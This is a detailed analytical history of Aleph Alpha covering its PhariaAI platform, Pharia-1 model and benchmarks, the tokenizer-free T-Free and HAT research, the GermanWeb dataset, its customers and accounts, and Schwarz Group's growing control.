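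Free models were probably an even bigger problem for Aleph Alpha than OpenAI's spending. In July 2024 Meta released Llama 3.1 with open weights, in versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, and most companies could use it commercially without paying. Meta had trained the largest version on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is nearly twice the estimate for GPT-4. At the illustrative prices from the introduction, such a training run would cost about $210 million, or 1.8 times the equity Aleph Alpha had raised in November 2023. The company would have had to spend more than all its investors' money to build a model that its customers could download for free.

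Customers also needed much more than a model. Aleph Alpha's *Introducing Pharia-1-LLM* illustrates this with two legal tasks. A standard test includes a multiple-choice question about the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. A company's lawyer would give the model a statute and a contract and ask whether the contract meets the statute's requirements. She needs software that can read both files, find the relevant clauses and show her where they are. The choice of model matters less to her, as long as it is good enough.

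Bergen found that F13, the text assistant for officials in Aleph Alpha's home state of Baden-Württemberg, already used an Aleph Alpha model for one part and a Mistral model for another.

### The parts of PhariaAI

Aleph Alpha's *What is PhariaAI?* lists four core components. The company's *PhariaAI Developer Guide* and *PhariaAI Administrator Guide* add three more that ordinary users never see.

| Task | Component | What it does |
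|---|---|---|
| Model hosting | PhariaInference | Runs the models and returns their answers |
| Document search | PhariaData | Prepares a customer's documents and searches them |
| Developer tools | PhariaStudio and PhariaEngine | Let programmers build, test and run their own AI applications, and fine-tune models |
| User assistant | PhariaAssistant | Answers questions, summarises and translates |
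| Operations | PhariaOS | Installs and monitors models, and manages users and their permissions |
| Expert feedback | PhariaCatch | Collects corrections and judgements from a customer's specialists |

PhariaEngine runs small programs called Skills. A bank could write one that checks loan applications for missing documents. Each Skill runs in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits which data and outside systems it can reach. Aleph Alpha says that audit trails reduce the risk further. They let an auditor reconstruct what a Skill did, which is useful to a bank whichever model the bank uses.

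The platform can also run on a customer's own servers and a cloud at the same time. A public authority could process confidential files in its own data centre and send non-sensitive requests to the cloud when its chips are busy. From May 2025, customers could also rent the whole platform on STACKIT, Schwarz Group's cloud, as Aleph Alpha (2025) announced.

Aleph Alpha called PhariaAI an "operating system for generative AI", which overstates it a little. PhariaAI runs on Kubernetes, widely used free software for managing programs on servers, and it can run free models. Aleph Alpha mostly contributed the layer between Kubernetes and the models.

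### From a civil servant's question to a sourced answer

Suppose a new employee in a city's building office wants to know whether a resident needs a permit for a garden shed. The office has loaded the state's building code into PhariaAI.

Before she asks anything, PhariaData extracts the text from the file and cuts it into short passages. A configuration example from Aleph Alpha sets their length at 384 tokens, or roughly 190 German words. An embedding model then turns each passage into a vector representing its meaning, so passages on similar subjects get similar vectors.

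When the employee types her question into PhariaAssistant, the software turns it into a vector too and looks for the passages with the closest vectors. This can find the right rule even if the code uses the phrase "buildings without habitable rooms" instead of "sheds". The platform can combine this with a keyword search called BM25, which favours passages that contain the question's words, especially rare ones. Keyword search works better when she asks about a paragraph by number, because the vectors of two neighbouring paragraphs may be almost the same. Aleph Alpha's *What is the Data and Search Platform?* calls the combination hybrid search.

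The assistant gives the best passages to a language model, which uses them to answer the question. According to Aleph Alpha's *Chat*, the answer appears on screen as the model writes it and comes with a list of references. The employee can click on a reference to see the passage where it appears in the building code and check whether the answer is right.

These references do not require AtMan, the company's method for measuring which words influenced an answer, because the search already has the source of each passage. They show which text the model received, but they don't prove that the model relied on it or understood it. The search can also miss relevant text. In the configuration example, the passages do not overlap, so a rule may end up in one passage and its exception for nature reserves in the next. If the search returns only the first, the answer will leave out the exception.

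The assistant has other limits, according to its documentation. It can't read scanned pages, which is a serious gap for authorities with paper archives. It also has no access to file names, so a request to summarise a file by name fails. It uses only the user's last five messages and its own last four when writing an answer.

### Whose models answer

Aleph Alpha's *Dynamic model management* lists five models that the company supports. Two are its own, Pharia-1 and Luminous-base. The other three are Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion, and Llama Guard, which checks text for harmful content. Customers can add models from the online library Hugging Face that work with vLLM, a free program for running language models.

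In practice, the assistant depends heavily on Meta's Llama models. Aleph Alpha's *Model recommendations for PhariaAssistant* recommends only versions of Llama, with the 70-billion-parameter model for most purposes because it follows instructions precisely and stays close to the source documents. *How to change which workers are deployed* shows that a standard installation starts Luminous-base and the three Meta models but not Pharia-1. Luminous-base, the smallest of the 2022 models, was probably kept because the search used it to produce vectors.

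The larger Llama model needs four A100 or H100 chips, which cost about $70,000 a year at $2 per chip-hour. That is a small expense for a federal agency but might be a significant one for a small town. The 8-billion-parameter model needs only half an A100 and is good at summaries, but it is less precise on complicated questions.

Aleph Alpha also sells a version for public authorities. *Pharia Government Assistant* says that the assistant's chat runs on Llama 3.3, while a separate Aleph Alpha model translates between more than 40 languages. STACKIT hosts the service, so German officials' questions stay in Europe, although Meta, an American company, trained the model that answers them. Meta can't read the questions or switch the model off. Authorities may well need only a model that runs locally, even if it was trained elsewhere. But using Llama makes Aleph Alpha easier to replace, because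 any competent software company can install the same free model.

### Pharia-1, a small model for German text

Aleph Alpha released Pharia-1-LLM-7B together with the platform. It has 7.04 billion parameters, a tenth as many as Luminous-supreme, but the team trained it on 7.7 trillion tokens, thirteen times as much text. The first 4.7 trillion took about eight weeks on 256 A100 chips. The remaining 3 trillion, which included newly available English data, took about two weeks on 256 of the faster H100s.

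The rule of thumb gives 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP for this. Aleph Alpha reports 4.4 × 10^23 in the model card. Its figure is probably higher because it includes the work of relating distant tokens to one another, which the rule leaves out. Even the higher figure is less than twice the compute of Luminous-supreme and about a fiftieth of the estimate for GPT-4. At $2 an hour, the 452,000 chip-hours cost about $900,000, which Aleph Alpha and many others could easily afford.

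The team had planned to find good training settings on a small model and scale them up by a fixed mathematical rule, but the 7-billion-parameter model became unstable after slight changes to the data or the length of the texts. The team dropped the rule and copied the learning rate, which sets how much the model is adjusted at each training step, from Meta's Llama 2.

The tokenizer was a clearer success. It splits an average German word into about 2.0 tokens, compared with 2.2 for Llama 3.1 and 2.5 for the small French model Mistral 7B. A customer with mostly German files therefore pays for about 10% fewer tokens than with Llama's tokenizer. For English text, Pharia-1 needs 16% more tokens than Llama.

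#### Training data and European law

Aleph Alpha advertised Pharia-1 as fully compliant with European copyright and privacy law. Most of its training text came from public collections of web pages, and the team added textbooks, laws, program code and scientific writing. They removed duplicates and pages full of symbols or repeated phrases. To reduce harmful content and personal data, they excluded 4.58 million popular websites, such as shops, forums, social networks and pornographic sites. Two thirds of the web text was in English and 8.5%, or 378 billion tokens, was in German.

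The EU's 2019 copyright directive lets companies copy works for automated analysis if they have lawful access, unless the owner has objected. For web pages, the objection has to be machine-readable. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts what companies may do with personal data. Aleph Alpha states in the model card that it followed both laws, but does not explain how it recognised objections or handled names that remained in the text. Leaving out forums and social networks surely helped with privacy. On copyright, a customer's lawyer has to rely on the company's statement.

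#### Test results

Aleph Alpha published two versions. The "control" version follows instructions but has no safety training. For the "aligned" version, the team added examples of good and bad answers, including refusals of dangerous requests. The company compared both with Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The figures are percentages except in the first row:

| Test | Pharia-1 control | Pharia-1 aligned | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
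|---|---|---|---|---|
| General instructions in German, graded from 1 to 5 | 3.10 | 3.00 | 3.08 | 2.89 |
| General knowledge in English (MMLU) | 48.4 | 52.5 | 65.9 | 62.4 |
| General knowledge in German | 42.8 | 48.8 | 58.9 | 53.7 |
| Law questions in German | 43.9 | 51.6 | 62.6 | 56.0 |
| Engineering questions in German | 38.9 | 42.6 | 52.9 | 53.3 |
| Choosing a plausible continuation in German (HellaSwag) | 48.7 | 63.3 | 59.8 | 58.3 |
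| School arithmetic problems (GSM8K) | 1.4 | 16.3 | 57.3 | 48.8 |
| Unsafe answers to provocative prompts (lower is better) | 35.0 | 8.9 | 3.0 | 5.1 |

In its press release, Aleph Alpha said that the models "stand on par" with the latest open models of similar size. This is true of the company's own grading of German answers, where Pharia-1 and Llama were practically level, but not of general knowledge, law or arithmetic. The engineering result also conflicts with Aleph Alpha's claim that Pharia-1 excelled in engineering. On the company's own engineering prompts, which are not public, Pharia-1 did almost as well as Llama (3.60 against 3.62 in German).

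Aleph Alpha argued that standard tests are a poor guide to practical use. It cited research in which changing the order of the answers lowered MMLU scores by up to 8 points, and in which some models lost up to 13 points on new questions in the style of GSM8K, a sign that they had seen the original ones in training. These are good reasons to ignore small differences, but the aligned version trailed Llama by 13 points on MMLU and 41 on GSM8K. Even after losing 13 points, Llama would still be far ahead in arithmetic. That gap matters for a clerk who calculates benefits, though it may not for one who summarises letters.

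The control version also gave unsafe answers to over a third of the provocative prompts, and even the aligned version gave about three times as many unsafe answers as Llama. Aleph Alpha presented the control version's lack of safety training as an advantage, since the model would not refuse legitimate work in critical applications. It left the safeguards to customers, as it had with Luminous.

#### How open Pharia-1 is

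Anyone can download the parameters of Pharia-1, which was never possible with Luminous, but the licence covers only non-commercial research and education. Companies need a contract with Aleph Alpha. A startup could build a product on Llama for free, and Llama was the stronger model, so outside developers had little reason to choose Pharia-1.

The European Open Source AI Index's *Pharia*, an item-by-item assessment of the model, credits Aleph Alpha with publishing the parameters and an unusually detailed account of the hardware and training. It found no list of the data sources and no scientific paper. Aleph Alpha had called the release of its training code unprecedented in the industry. The assessors found a reasonably documented general library for training models, but nothing that showed how the company had used it for Pharia-1. Another laboratory could therefore run the model and learn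 from the library, but could not repeat the training.

### Who bought it, and who used it

In September 2024 Andrulis told Bergen that Aleph Alpha had "30 to 40" customers and did 90 to 95% of its business in Germany. There is much less public evidence that these customers used the software than one would expect from the number of announcements.

Baden-Württemberg was PhariaAI's first customer, and its administration had been using F13 since July 2024. According to heise online, the partners behind F13 offered it to authorities nationwide that October for €1.50 per workstation per month and hoped to equip 500 administrations by the end of 2025. At that price, 1.1 million workstations would bring in €20 million a year, which Aleph Alpha would have to share with Schwarz Digits and others. F13 could help the company make contacts in local government, but it was unlikely to pay for much research.

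In October 2024 the Federal Employment Agency, which pays unemployment benefit and helps people find work, signed a framework agreement with Aleph Alpha for up to €19 million. The agency has 115,000 employees and expects to lose up to 35% of them by 2032, so it wanted AI to help prepare decisions and find information. The agreement runs for two years with an option for two more, and the IT company Materna would connect the software to the agency's systems (Nemitz, 2024, *The Federal Employment Agency concludes framework agreement with Alep Alpha*). Under a framework agreement, the customer can normally order less than the maximum. Over four years, the maximum comes to about €41 per employee per year.

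How the agency used the agreement is hard to establish. Capgemini (2025) describes a pilot there in which AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in several steps, prepared tickets in the agency's project software for a person to approve. Capgemini mentions Aleph Alpha's models alongside Llama, Mistral and the Chinese model Qwen, so it isn't clear which ones the pilot used. The agency's January 2026 list of AI applications includes an assistant for all staff that writes text and works with documents, and a tool that generates text in more than 40 languages (Bundesagentur für Arbeit, 2026). Both resemble functions of PhariaAI, but the list does not name their supplier.

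Bundesagentur für Arbeit's *Weisung 202606016 vom 23.06.2026* (2026) orders all unemployment insurance service centres to introduce another tool, software that drafts replies to messages, after a trial with 250 employees. The tool's user groups are labelled "AzureCloud", which suggests that it runs on the cloud of Microsoft, a competitor. If so, the agency was expanding generative AI on an American platform less than two years after its agreement with Aleph Alpha.

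It is even less certain that the German armed forces were a customer. In May 2024 the American chipmaker Cerebras announced that it would train models with Aleph Alpha for BWI, the armed forces' IT provider. The announcement describes plans and does not show that soldiers or officials ever used the models.

In the summer of 2024 Aleph Alpha also founded a joint venture with the German branch of the consultancy PwC, and Andrulis expected it to announce several prominent deals that autumn. Aleph Alpha's group accounts show that outside shareholders owned just under €1 million of the equity in its subsidiaries and that their share of the 2025 profit was €564. If the outside shareholder is PwC, the joint venture roughly broke even that year.

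SAP and Bosch were both investors, so some of their business with Aleph Alpha may be part of the €60 million in orders from the 2023 funding round. The published breakdown does not divide that sum by company.

### A sensible move or a retreat

Two investors thought the new strategy suited the company. Ludwig Ensthaler of 468 Capital told Bergen that Aleph Alpha was "best positioned" to serve German businesses with strict privacy and legal requirements. Adrian Locher of the Berlin venture capital firm Merantix, who was not a known backer of Aleph Alpha, said that specialised applications could flourish in Europe and that the company did not have to be the "OpenAI of Europe" to succeed. The compute figures partly support them, since Aleph Alpha could not have paid for a model like the largest Llama, and a mediocre one would have been almost worthless once Meta was giving better ones away.

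Others close to the company told Bergen that slow decisions and the pressure of being a national champion had also held it back. Luminous had received no notable updates while Mistral released one model after another. Former employees said Andrulis had concentrated on German customers despite an internal push to expand abroad. Thomas Odenwald, who left in April 2024 after four months as a vice president, partly blamed German businesses, which he found slow to decide and afraid of risk. On this view, the company had fallen behind because of its own problems, and the change in the market was a respectable way to explain it.

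Aleph Alpha also had to find a place among much larger firms. The Decoder described its new business as an operating system plus consulting. Materna had become its first "Platinum" partner for public administration that May (Materna, 2024), and Deloitte and PwC helped authorities install F13. Such partners can reach far more customers than a company with 200 employees. But they can also install Llama without Aleph Alpha, and a customer who trusts its consultant may not care whose software connects the model to its files.

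The Aleph Alpha accounts make it possible to test both views, at least roughly. The amounts are in millions of euros:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 31.0 | 41.5 |
| Staff costs | 13.0 | 32.0 |
| Purchased services | 9.8 | 16.0 |
| Other operating expenses | 18.7 | 26.9 |
| Net loss | 2.1 | 34.1 |

Revenue had been just under €1 million in 2023, so 2024 was a remarkable improvement, though orders from investors contributed. The company beat its €20 million target by more than half. Its 2025 revenue fell about 40% short of the €70 million it had forecast. The 2024 loss was small partly because of €9.5 million in other operating income, which almost disappeared the following year.

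In 2025 Aleph Alpha's revenue rose by €10.5 million and its operating costs by €32 million. Its costs look more like those of a consultancy, which has to pay more people for every new project, than those of a software company, which can sell another copy of its product at little extra cost. However, the accounts do not separate the staff who advised customers from those who developed PhariaAI. If most of the new employees were developers, the spending could still have paid off later.

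## 2025, models that work without a tokenizer

In January 2025 Aleph Alpha announced a language model design that does not need a tokenizer to cut text into tokens. PhariaAI relied heavily on Meta's Llama models, but the company's researchers were still trying to improve on them. They chose to work on the problems tokenizers cause, which American laboratories had less reason to solve because English is affected least.

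### What a tokenizer does to "Bundeskanzler"

Developers usually fit a tokenizer to a large sample of text before they train the model. The most common method, byte pair encoding, starts with single bytes, the units in which computers store text. It merges the most frequent adjacent pair in the sample into a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. Llama 3's vocabulary has 128,000 tokens. If the sample is mostly English, most of the merges produce English words or parts of them.

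Aleph Alpha's *Breaking Free of Tokenizers* gives the example of "Bundeskanzler", the title of Germany's head of government, which takes four tokens, while "chancellor" takes one. Each token needs its own pass through the model, so at 2 operations per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters uses 64 billion operations on the German word and 16 billion on the English one.

The fragments also make fine-tuning harder. A model receives each token as an ID number, without the letters inside it, so it needs many examples to learn that "telephone" and "Telefon" mean the same thing. A manufacturer with a few thousand engineering patents may not have enough text to teach a model its technical terms, which the tokenizer splits into fragments.

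Official German is a particularly bad case. In *Sauerkraut, Not Burgers*, a later post on the company's blog, Hartel and Dürr quote part of a municipal notice about registering one's address. Its words average 11.7 characters in German and 5.7 in English translation. Lumi and F13, the company's assistants for residents and officials, had to process this sort of text.

A larger vocabulary helps, but it takes up a lot of parameters. A model needs a table with one vector for each token, the embedding layer, and usually a second table of the same size at the end to score every token as a possible next one. Deiseroth, Brack and colleagues (2024), in *T-FREE*, work this out for Cohere's Command-R, which has 256,000 tokens and vectors of 12,288 numbers:

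2 × 256,000 × 12,288 ≈ 6.3 billion parameters

Much of a tokenizer's vocabulary is wasted on near duplicates, such as the same word with and without a capital letter. They made up between 15% and 35% of the tokens in the vocabularies examined, and the model has to learn each one separately.

### T-Free, or words as overlapping triplets

Björn Deiseroth, who had also led the work on AtMan, proposed T-Free with colleagues from Aleph Alpha and several German research institutes. T-Free splits text at spaces, digits and punctuation, and keeps every word whole. It then adds a space at each end of the word and lists all the sequences of three characters, called trigrams. "Bundeskanzler" has 13 of them (the underscore stands for a space):

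_Bu, Bun, und, nde, des, esk, ska, kan, anz, nzl, zle, ler, er_

A hash function, a fixed formula that turns text into a seemingly random number, assigns each trigram to several rows of a table. The team's model with about 3 billion parameters uses 7 rows per trigram and a table of about 8,000 rows. "Bundeskanzler" therefore activates 13 × 7 = 91 rows, or slightly fewer if two trigrams happen to share one. The word's vector is the sum of these rows:

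vector = E[r₁] + E[r₂] + … + E[r₉₁]

The shorter word "Kanzler" has seven trigrams, five of which also occur in "Bundeskanzler". T-Free computes 3 of the 7 hashes for each trigram from lower-case letters, so "Kan" and "kan" also share three rows. The two words therefore share 5 × 7 + 3 = 38 of the 49 rows for "Kanzler", and training on one word also adjusts the vector for the other. Because the overlap depends only on spelling, "Kanzler" also shares half the trigrams of "Kanzel" (pulpit), and the model has to tell them apart by the remaining rows and the context.

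The output works the same way in reverse. For each of the 8,000 rows, the model estimates the probability ŷ that the next word uses it. The training penalty compares these estimates with the correct pattern, in which y is 1 for the word's rows and 0 for all others:

penalty = −Σ [y · log ŷ + (1 − y) · log(1 − ŷ)]

To write a word, the program compares the estimates with the patterns of about 100,000 words in a dictionary and chooses the best match.

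Replacing a 64,000-token vocabulary with 8,000 rows shrinks the embedding layer by 87.5%. In a test with small models, this cut the parameter count from 1.07 billion to 0.84 billion, and the T-Free model still did slightly better on average across 18 English benchmarks. Tables with 2,000 rows or fewer gave some very poor results.

T-Free also needs far fewer steps for languages other than English. Deiseroth and colleagues counted tokens per word in Wikipedia articles:

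| Method | English | German | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-Free | 1.16 | 1.18 | 1.34 |
| Command-R | 1.15 | 1.41 | 1.59 |
| Llama 3 | 1.23 | 1.82 | 2.21 |
| Mistral | 1.40 | 1.93 | 2.56 |
| The team's own tokenizer, fitted to English | 1.28 | 2.00 | 11.43 |

These counts depend on the sample and the definition of a word, and Aleph Alpha had reported a higher figure for Llama in German when it released Pharia-1. The ranking is still clear. Cohere's large vocabulary already removes much of the German penalty, but it requires those 6.3 billion parameters.

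The team tested how well the method transfers to a new language by training two models of about 3 billion parameters on English, then continuing with mostly German text. After 20,000 steps, the T-Free model had improved by about 5% on German versions of two benchmarks and had almost reached its English level, while the model with an ordinary tokenizer had barely improved. However, the team had fitted that tokenizer (last row of the table) to English alone, so a commercial model would probably have done better.

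Deiseroth and colleagues noted that very long words might cause numerical problems, because their vectors are sums of many rows. They considered this insignificant because words of more than ten characters are rare in their training data. But that data was English, and the average word in the municipal notice has more than ten characters.

The dictionary is a bigger limitation. T-Free can read any word but can write only those in its dictionary, and German speakers form new compounds all the time. A model for a building authority could hardly work with a dictionary of 100,000 words unless someone kept adding to it.

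### HAT, or one vector per word

The Hierarchical Autoregressive Transformer, or HAT, removes the dictionary by spelling words out. Neitemeier, Deiseroth and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Autoregressive Transformers*, combine three transformers. A small encoder turns the characters of each word into one vector. A large model, the backbone, takes the vectors of all the words so far and produces a vector that describes the next word. A small decoder then writes that word one character at a time:

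eᵢ = encoder(characters of word i)

pᵢ = backbone(e₁, …, eᵢ)

next character = decoder(pᵢ, characters of the new word so far)

Suppose the text so far is "Der Bundeskanzler" and the next word is "spricht" (speaks). The backbone runs once to produce a vector for that word. The decoder then runs eight times, once for each of the seven letters and once for the marker that ends the word. The finished word goes through the encoder, and the cycle starts again. All three parts are trained together, so nobody has to fit a vocabulary beforehand, and the model can write any word it can spell letter by letter.

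HAT saves computation because the expensive backbone runs once per word instead of once per token. In the team's English training data, 1,000 tokens correspond to about 690 words and 4,100 bytes. A model with 7.0 billion parameters and a tokenizer uses each parameter once per token. At equal cost, HAT can have a backbone of 9.2 billion parameters, with 55 million each in the encoder and decoder:

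tokenizer: 1,000 × 7.0 billion = 7.0 trillion

HAT: 690 × 9.2 billion + 2 × (4,100 + 690) × 55 million ≈ 6.9 trillion

The larger backbone needs more memory, which is the price of this arrangement.

Neitemeier and colleagues trained pairs of models matched in this way at three sizes, on the same 1.2 trillion bytes of English. The results on standard English tests were about equal, so the larger backbone brought little benefit there. At the largest size, HAT won 9 of 17 tests and lost 8, but four of its wins were on versions of a single test, Lambada, in which a model has to supply the last word of a passage. On one version it scored 43.1 against 25.6. HAT was slightly behind on general knowledge (32.0 against 32.6) and simple science questions (76.6 against 79.4).

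HAT was much better than the ordinary model at handling damaged text. The team swapped, replaced or deleted 10% of the characters in each word of a prompt, or put the whole prompt in capitals, and measured how far the scores fell. When prompts were in capitals, the ordinary model lost three times as much accuracy as HAT. When a prompt misspelled "brown" in the sentence about the quick brown fox, HAT completed the sentence correctly, while the ordinary model continued with something about the 1980s. Tolerating typos would be useful in a citizens' chatbot, where people type quickly.

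The team also continued training the middle-sized pair of models on German. HAT reached higher German scores and lost less of its English ability. It trained 1.9 times as fast because the other model's tokenizer split German words into many small pieces. That tokenizer was built from English text only, so the speed gap is close to a worst case for the model that uses it.

Splitting text at spaces does not work for Chinese, which has none, and works poorly for mathematics and program code. Later versions therefore follow the Unicode rules for finding word boundaries. Aleph Alpha's researchers grant that any such rule is technically a kind of tokenizer, but they point out that HAT needs no large table of vectors and can exploit similar spellings.

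### The partnership with AMD

Aleph Alpha presented HAT in Davos on 22 January 2025 and announced a partnership with Schwarz Digits and the American chipmaker AMD. AMD contributed its MI300 chips and the help of Silo AI, a Helsinki laboratory it had bought the year before. Schwarz Digits was to provide data centres through STACKIT. In its announcement, Aleph Alpha (2025) said that the design could reduce the cost and carbon footprint of training in Finnish by 70% compared with the alternatives. Techzine's *Aleph Alpha solves a fundamental GenAI problem* called the near absence of Nvidia, whose chips most AI companies use, interesting.

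The 70% came from the companies' own comparison, on a single server, of the new design with models that use tokenizers. It is not a measurement of a full training run, which uses many servers and loses time on communication between them. Still, it is plausible. Aleph Alpha's *T-Free*, a blog post on the Finnish experiment, reports that HAT covers 7.96 bytes of Finnish per step and a comparable model from Apple only 2.68. HAT therefore needs about 66% fewer steps for the same text:

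1 − 2.68 / 7.96 ≈ 0.66

Nearly all of the saving could come from the shorter sequences, so the figure is little help in judging whether AMD's chips are cheaper than Nvidia's. Apple's model was trained mainly on English, and a tokenizer fitted to Finnish would narrow the gap.

The same experiment weakens another claim in the announcement, that fine-tuning current models on new languages often proves ineffective. The team first trained a 7-billion-parameter HAT model on 1.9 trillion words of English. It then trained both this model and Apple's on a further 54 billion words, two thirds of them Finnish. Both learned Finnish and outperformed Viking-7B, which had been trained on Nordic languages from the start. HAT followed instructions better than Apple's model but was worse at mathematics, which was missing from its training data. The ordinary tokenizer in Apple's model evidently did not stop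 it from learning Finnish, but it made the model about three times as expensive to run in that language, which is reason enough to look for an alternative.

It is unclear how much difference the partnership made in practice. When Aleph Alpha later published optimised software for running its HAT models, the instructions called for an Nvidia chip.

### The models Aleph Alpha released

In April 2025 Aleph Alpha released HAT versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Meta's small open model. The team removed Llama's tokenizer and both of its large tables, kept the layers in between as the backbone, and added a new encoder and decoder. It froze the backbone for the first 2,000 training steps so that the new parts could adjust to it, then trained everything together. The main phase used 134 billion words, about 1% of what Meta used for the original, according to *A Family of LLMs Liberated from Static Vocabularies*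 (2026), the team's report on these models. The result has 7.2 billion parameters, over 10% fewer than Llama.

Aleph Alpha's *llama-3_1-8b-tfree-hat-sft*, the model card, compares the two before any training in following instructions. The first five rows are scores in percent:

| Test | HAT version | Original Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge in English (MMLU) | 65.7 | 66.8 |
| General knowledge in German (MMMLU) | 59.1 | 57.8 |
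| Simple science questions in German (ARC Easy) | 77.8 | 71.3 |
| School arithmetic in English (GSM8K) | 50.9 | 50.9 |
| Trivia in English (TriviaQA) | 62.3 | 69.5 |
| Bytes per step in English | 5.2 | 4.3 |
| Bytes per step in German | 6.1 | 3.4 |

The conversion worked well for so little training. The HAT version did better than the original Llama in German and nearly as well in English, and it needed 44% fewer steps for the German knowledge test. But the German gains may come from the additional training text rather than the new design, because about 7% of that text was German, roughly 9 billion words that the original Llama never had. A fair test would have trained Llama on the same text with its tokenizer in place.

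A similar doubt applies to the chat version, which Aleph Alpha trained further on pairs of better and worse answers. In German comparisons judged by another language model, it won 71% against Meta's own chat version of Llama but only 51% against Tulu 3.1, which outside researchers had built from the same Llama model without changing the tokenizer. The advantage over Meta's version therefore probably has more to do with the later training than with HAT. That training also lowered the trivia score to 41.6, compared with 64.6 for Meta's version.

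Later in 2025 came a HAT model that owed no parameters to Meta. Aleph Alpha trained TFree-HAT 7B from scratch on nearly 4 trillion words of English and German. The rule of thumb for training compute, counting words instead of tokens, gives:

6 × (7 × 10^9) × (4 × 10^12) ≈ 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP

That is about a quarter of what Meta needed for Llama 3.1 8B, and would cost a little under $1 million at the illustrative prices from the introduction. According to Aleph Alpha's *Introducing TFree-HAT 7B*, the chat version beat Llama on 67% of the German benchmarks and matched it in English. The judging model picked its German answers 75% of the time. This is a much better result than that of Pharia-1, which trailed Llama by a wide margin in general knowledge the year before. The family later included a converted version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama.

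HAT's fewer steps may not make it faster, because a server normally answers many users at once and advances all the answers together, one token at a time. With HAT, one user's next word may be "in" while another's is "Bundeskanzler", so the decoder finishes them at different times and the backbone has to wait or work on incomplete groups. The server also has to store intermediate results for bytes and words separately. The team adapted the free program vLLM to handle this and published its modified copy. In the model card for the converted Llama, the team still warned that the public software was not optimised and left speed measurements for later, although customers pay for servers by the hour and needed those measurements most.

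The models' licence allowed only research and education, so it did not let businesses try them in their products. PhariaAI's documentation lists five supported models, and none of them is a HAT model.

Research on the problem has continued elsewhere. *Byte Language Models* (2026) studies models that process individual bytes without grouping them into words. *To Each Language Its Tokenizer* (2026) keeps the tokenizer but gives each language a small vocabulary of 24,000 tokens instead of a shared one of 256,000. This removes about 91% of the embedding parameters, slightly more than T-Free did, though T-Free was compared with a smaller vocabulary. It also encodes Croatian text in 23% fewer tokens than Google's Gemma 3. Such a model should also be easier to run on existing software. Aleph Alpha returned to an ordinary tokenizer for Kolibri, its October 2026 model.

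### GermanWeb, a dataset for better German

A model also needs enough good German text to learn from. FineWeb2, a large public collection of web text in over 1,000 languages, is less than a fifth the size of its English counterpart, and German makes up under 1.4% of it. *Aleph-Alpha-GermanWeb* (Burns, Parcalabescu and colleagues, 2025) describes a German dataset of about 630 billion words, built from three sources, which Aleph Alpha released for others to use.

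The first source was Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The team took six snapshots from September 2024 to February 2025, with 10.9 billion documents in total. Removing unwanted websites and other languages left 664 million. Further rules discarded documents with fewer than 50 words, too many repeated lines or too few common German words such as "der" and "und". Hartel and Dürr found that a filter with the usual list of common English words would throw out 87% of German documents, while the German list rejects 0.6%. Removing duplicates left 152 million documents, 1.4% of the original number.

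For the second part, the team sorted the German documents in FineWeb2 by quality. Six small models scored each document for grammar, educational value and resemblance to instructions or conversations. The grammar models were weak, with a precision of 63% and 67%, where guessing gets 50%. Resemblance to instructions or conversations counted for 10 of the 20 possible points. The top category required 12, so no document could reach it on grammar and educational value alone.

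The third and largest part, 329 billion words, is synthetic. A 12-billion-parameter model from Mistral rewrote FineWeb2 documents as simpler or more educational texts, summaries, questions with answers, or lists of facts. The rewrites present the same facts in several forms but add no new ones.

Burns and colleagues then trained models with 1 billion parameters on samples from each part, and all three parts gave better average results on German tests than unsorted FineWeb2. They repeated the comparison for two of the parts with HAT models of 8 billion parameters. HAT was a sensible choice because a tokenizer can favour the dataset most similar to the text it was fitted to. The synthetic text also gave better results than an equal mix of FineWeb2 and carefully chosen sources such as Wikipedia, books and parliamentary transcripts.

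But the gains were uneven. In the smaller models, the synthetic text helped most on MMMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, while good original text helped more with choosing a plausible end to a story. MMMLU is a translation of MMLU, and the team had included MMLU questions in the examples of good text it used to train its instruction filters. Both the sorting and the rewriting may therefore have favoured text that looks like an exam. Burns and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, writing that synthetic data may be "gaming" popular tests by imitating their format.

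Hartel and Dürr also advised against relying on machine translation to fill the gap, after finding many errors in translated samples. They add that even a correct translation still describes American life, so a model learns to discuss buying a house in Miami in good German but not renting a flat in Berlin. They estimate that a state-of-the-art model needs about 4 trillion German tokens, counting repetitions, and that public datasets offer at most 1.94 trillion. Aleph Alpha therefore kept expanding its own collection, with a new system that can add each month's crawl as it appears.

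## 2025 and early 2026, Schwarz Group's growing role and the change of leadership

Schwarz Group was becoming Aleph Alpha's most important backer while the company's researchers were trying to do without tokenizers. It had been one of three lead investors in the 2023 funding round. During 2025 its cloud service began selling PhariaAI, and one of its managers became co-chief executive of Aleph Alpha. By the end of January 2026 Jonas Andrulis had left, and Schwarz had announced plans to buy out Bosch, another large shareholder.

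### Why a supermarket group wanted an AI company

With 604,000 employees, Schwarz Group has a lot of paperwork that a language model could help with. Schwarz Group (2026) reports that its companies use Aleph Alpha's technology to draft contracts, compare contract documents and screen legal texts, and are working on agents for more complicated procedures. Christian Müller, co-head of Schwarz Digits, said that every organisation has specialised expertise in its data "that it should never relinquish". The prices Lidl pays its suppliers are probably a good example, since Lidl would be unlikely to want them on a server owned by Amazon, which also sells groceries.

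Schwarz could have bought such software without buying shares, so its larger motive was probably its cloud business. The group founded Schwarz Digits in 2023 and wants it to compete with Amazon Web Services and Microsoft's Azure, according to Heise's *Upheaval at Aleph Alpha*. Both rivals sell AI along with their servers, so the group's cloud service, STACKIT, needed something similar. Aleph Alpha also suited the group's "AI Codex", internal rules that its partners must accept. Schwarz Digits' *Artificial intelligence*, the announcement of the 2023 investment, lists explainability among the requirements, and traceable answers were Aleph Alpha's speciality at the time.

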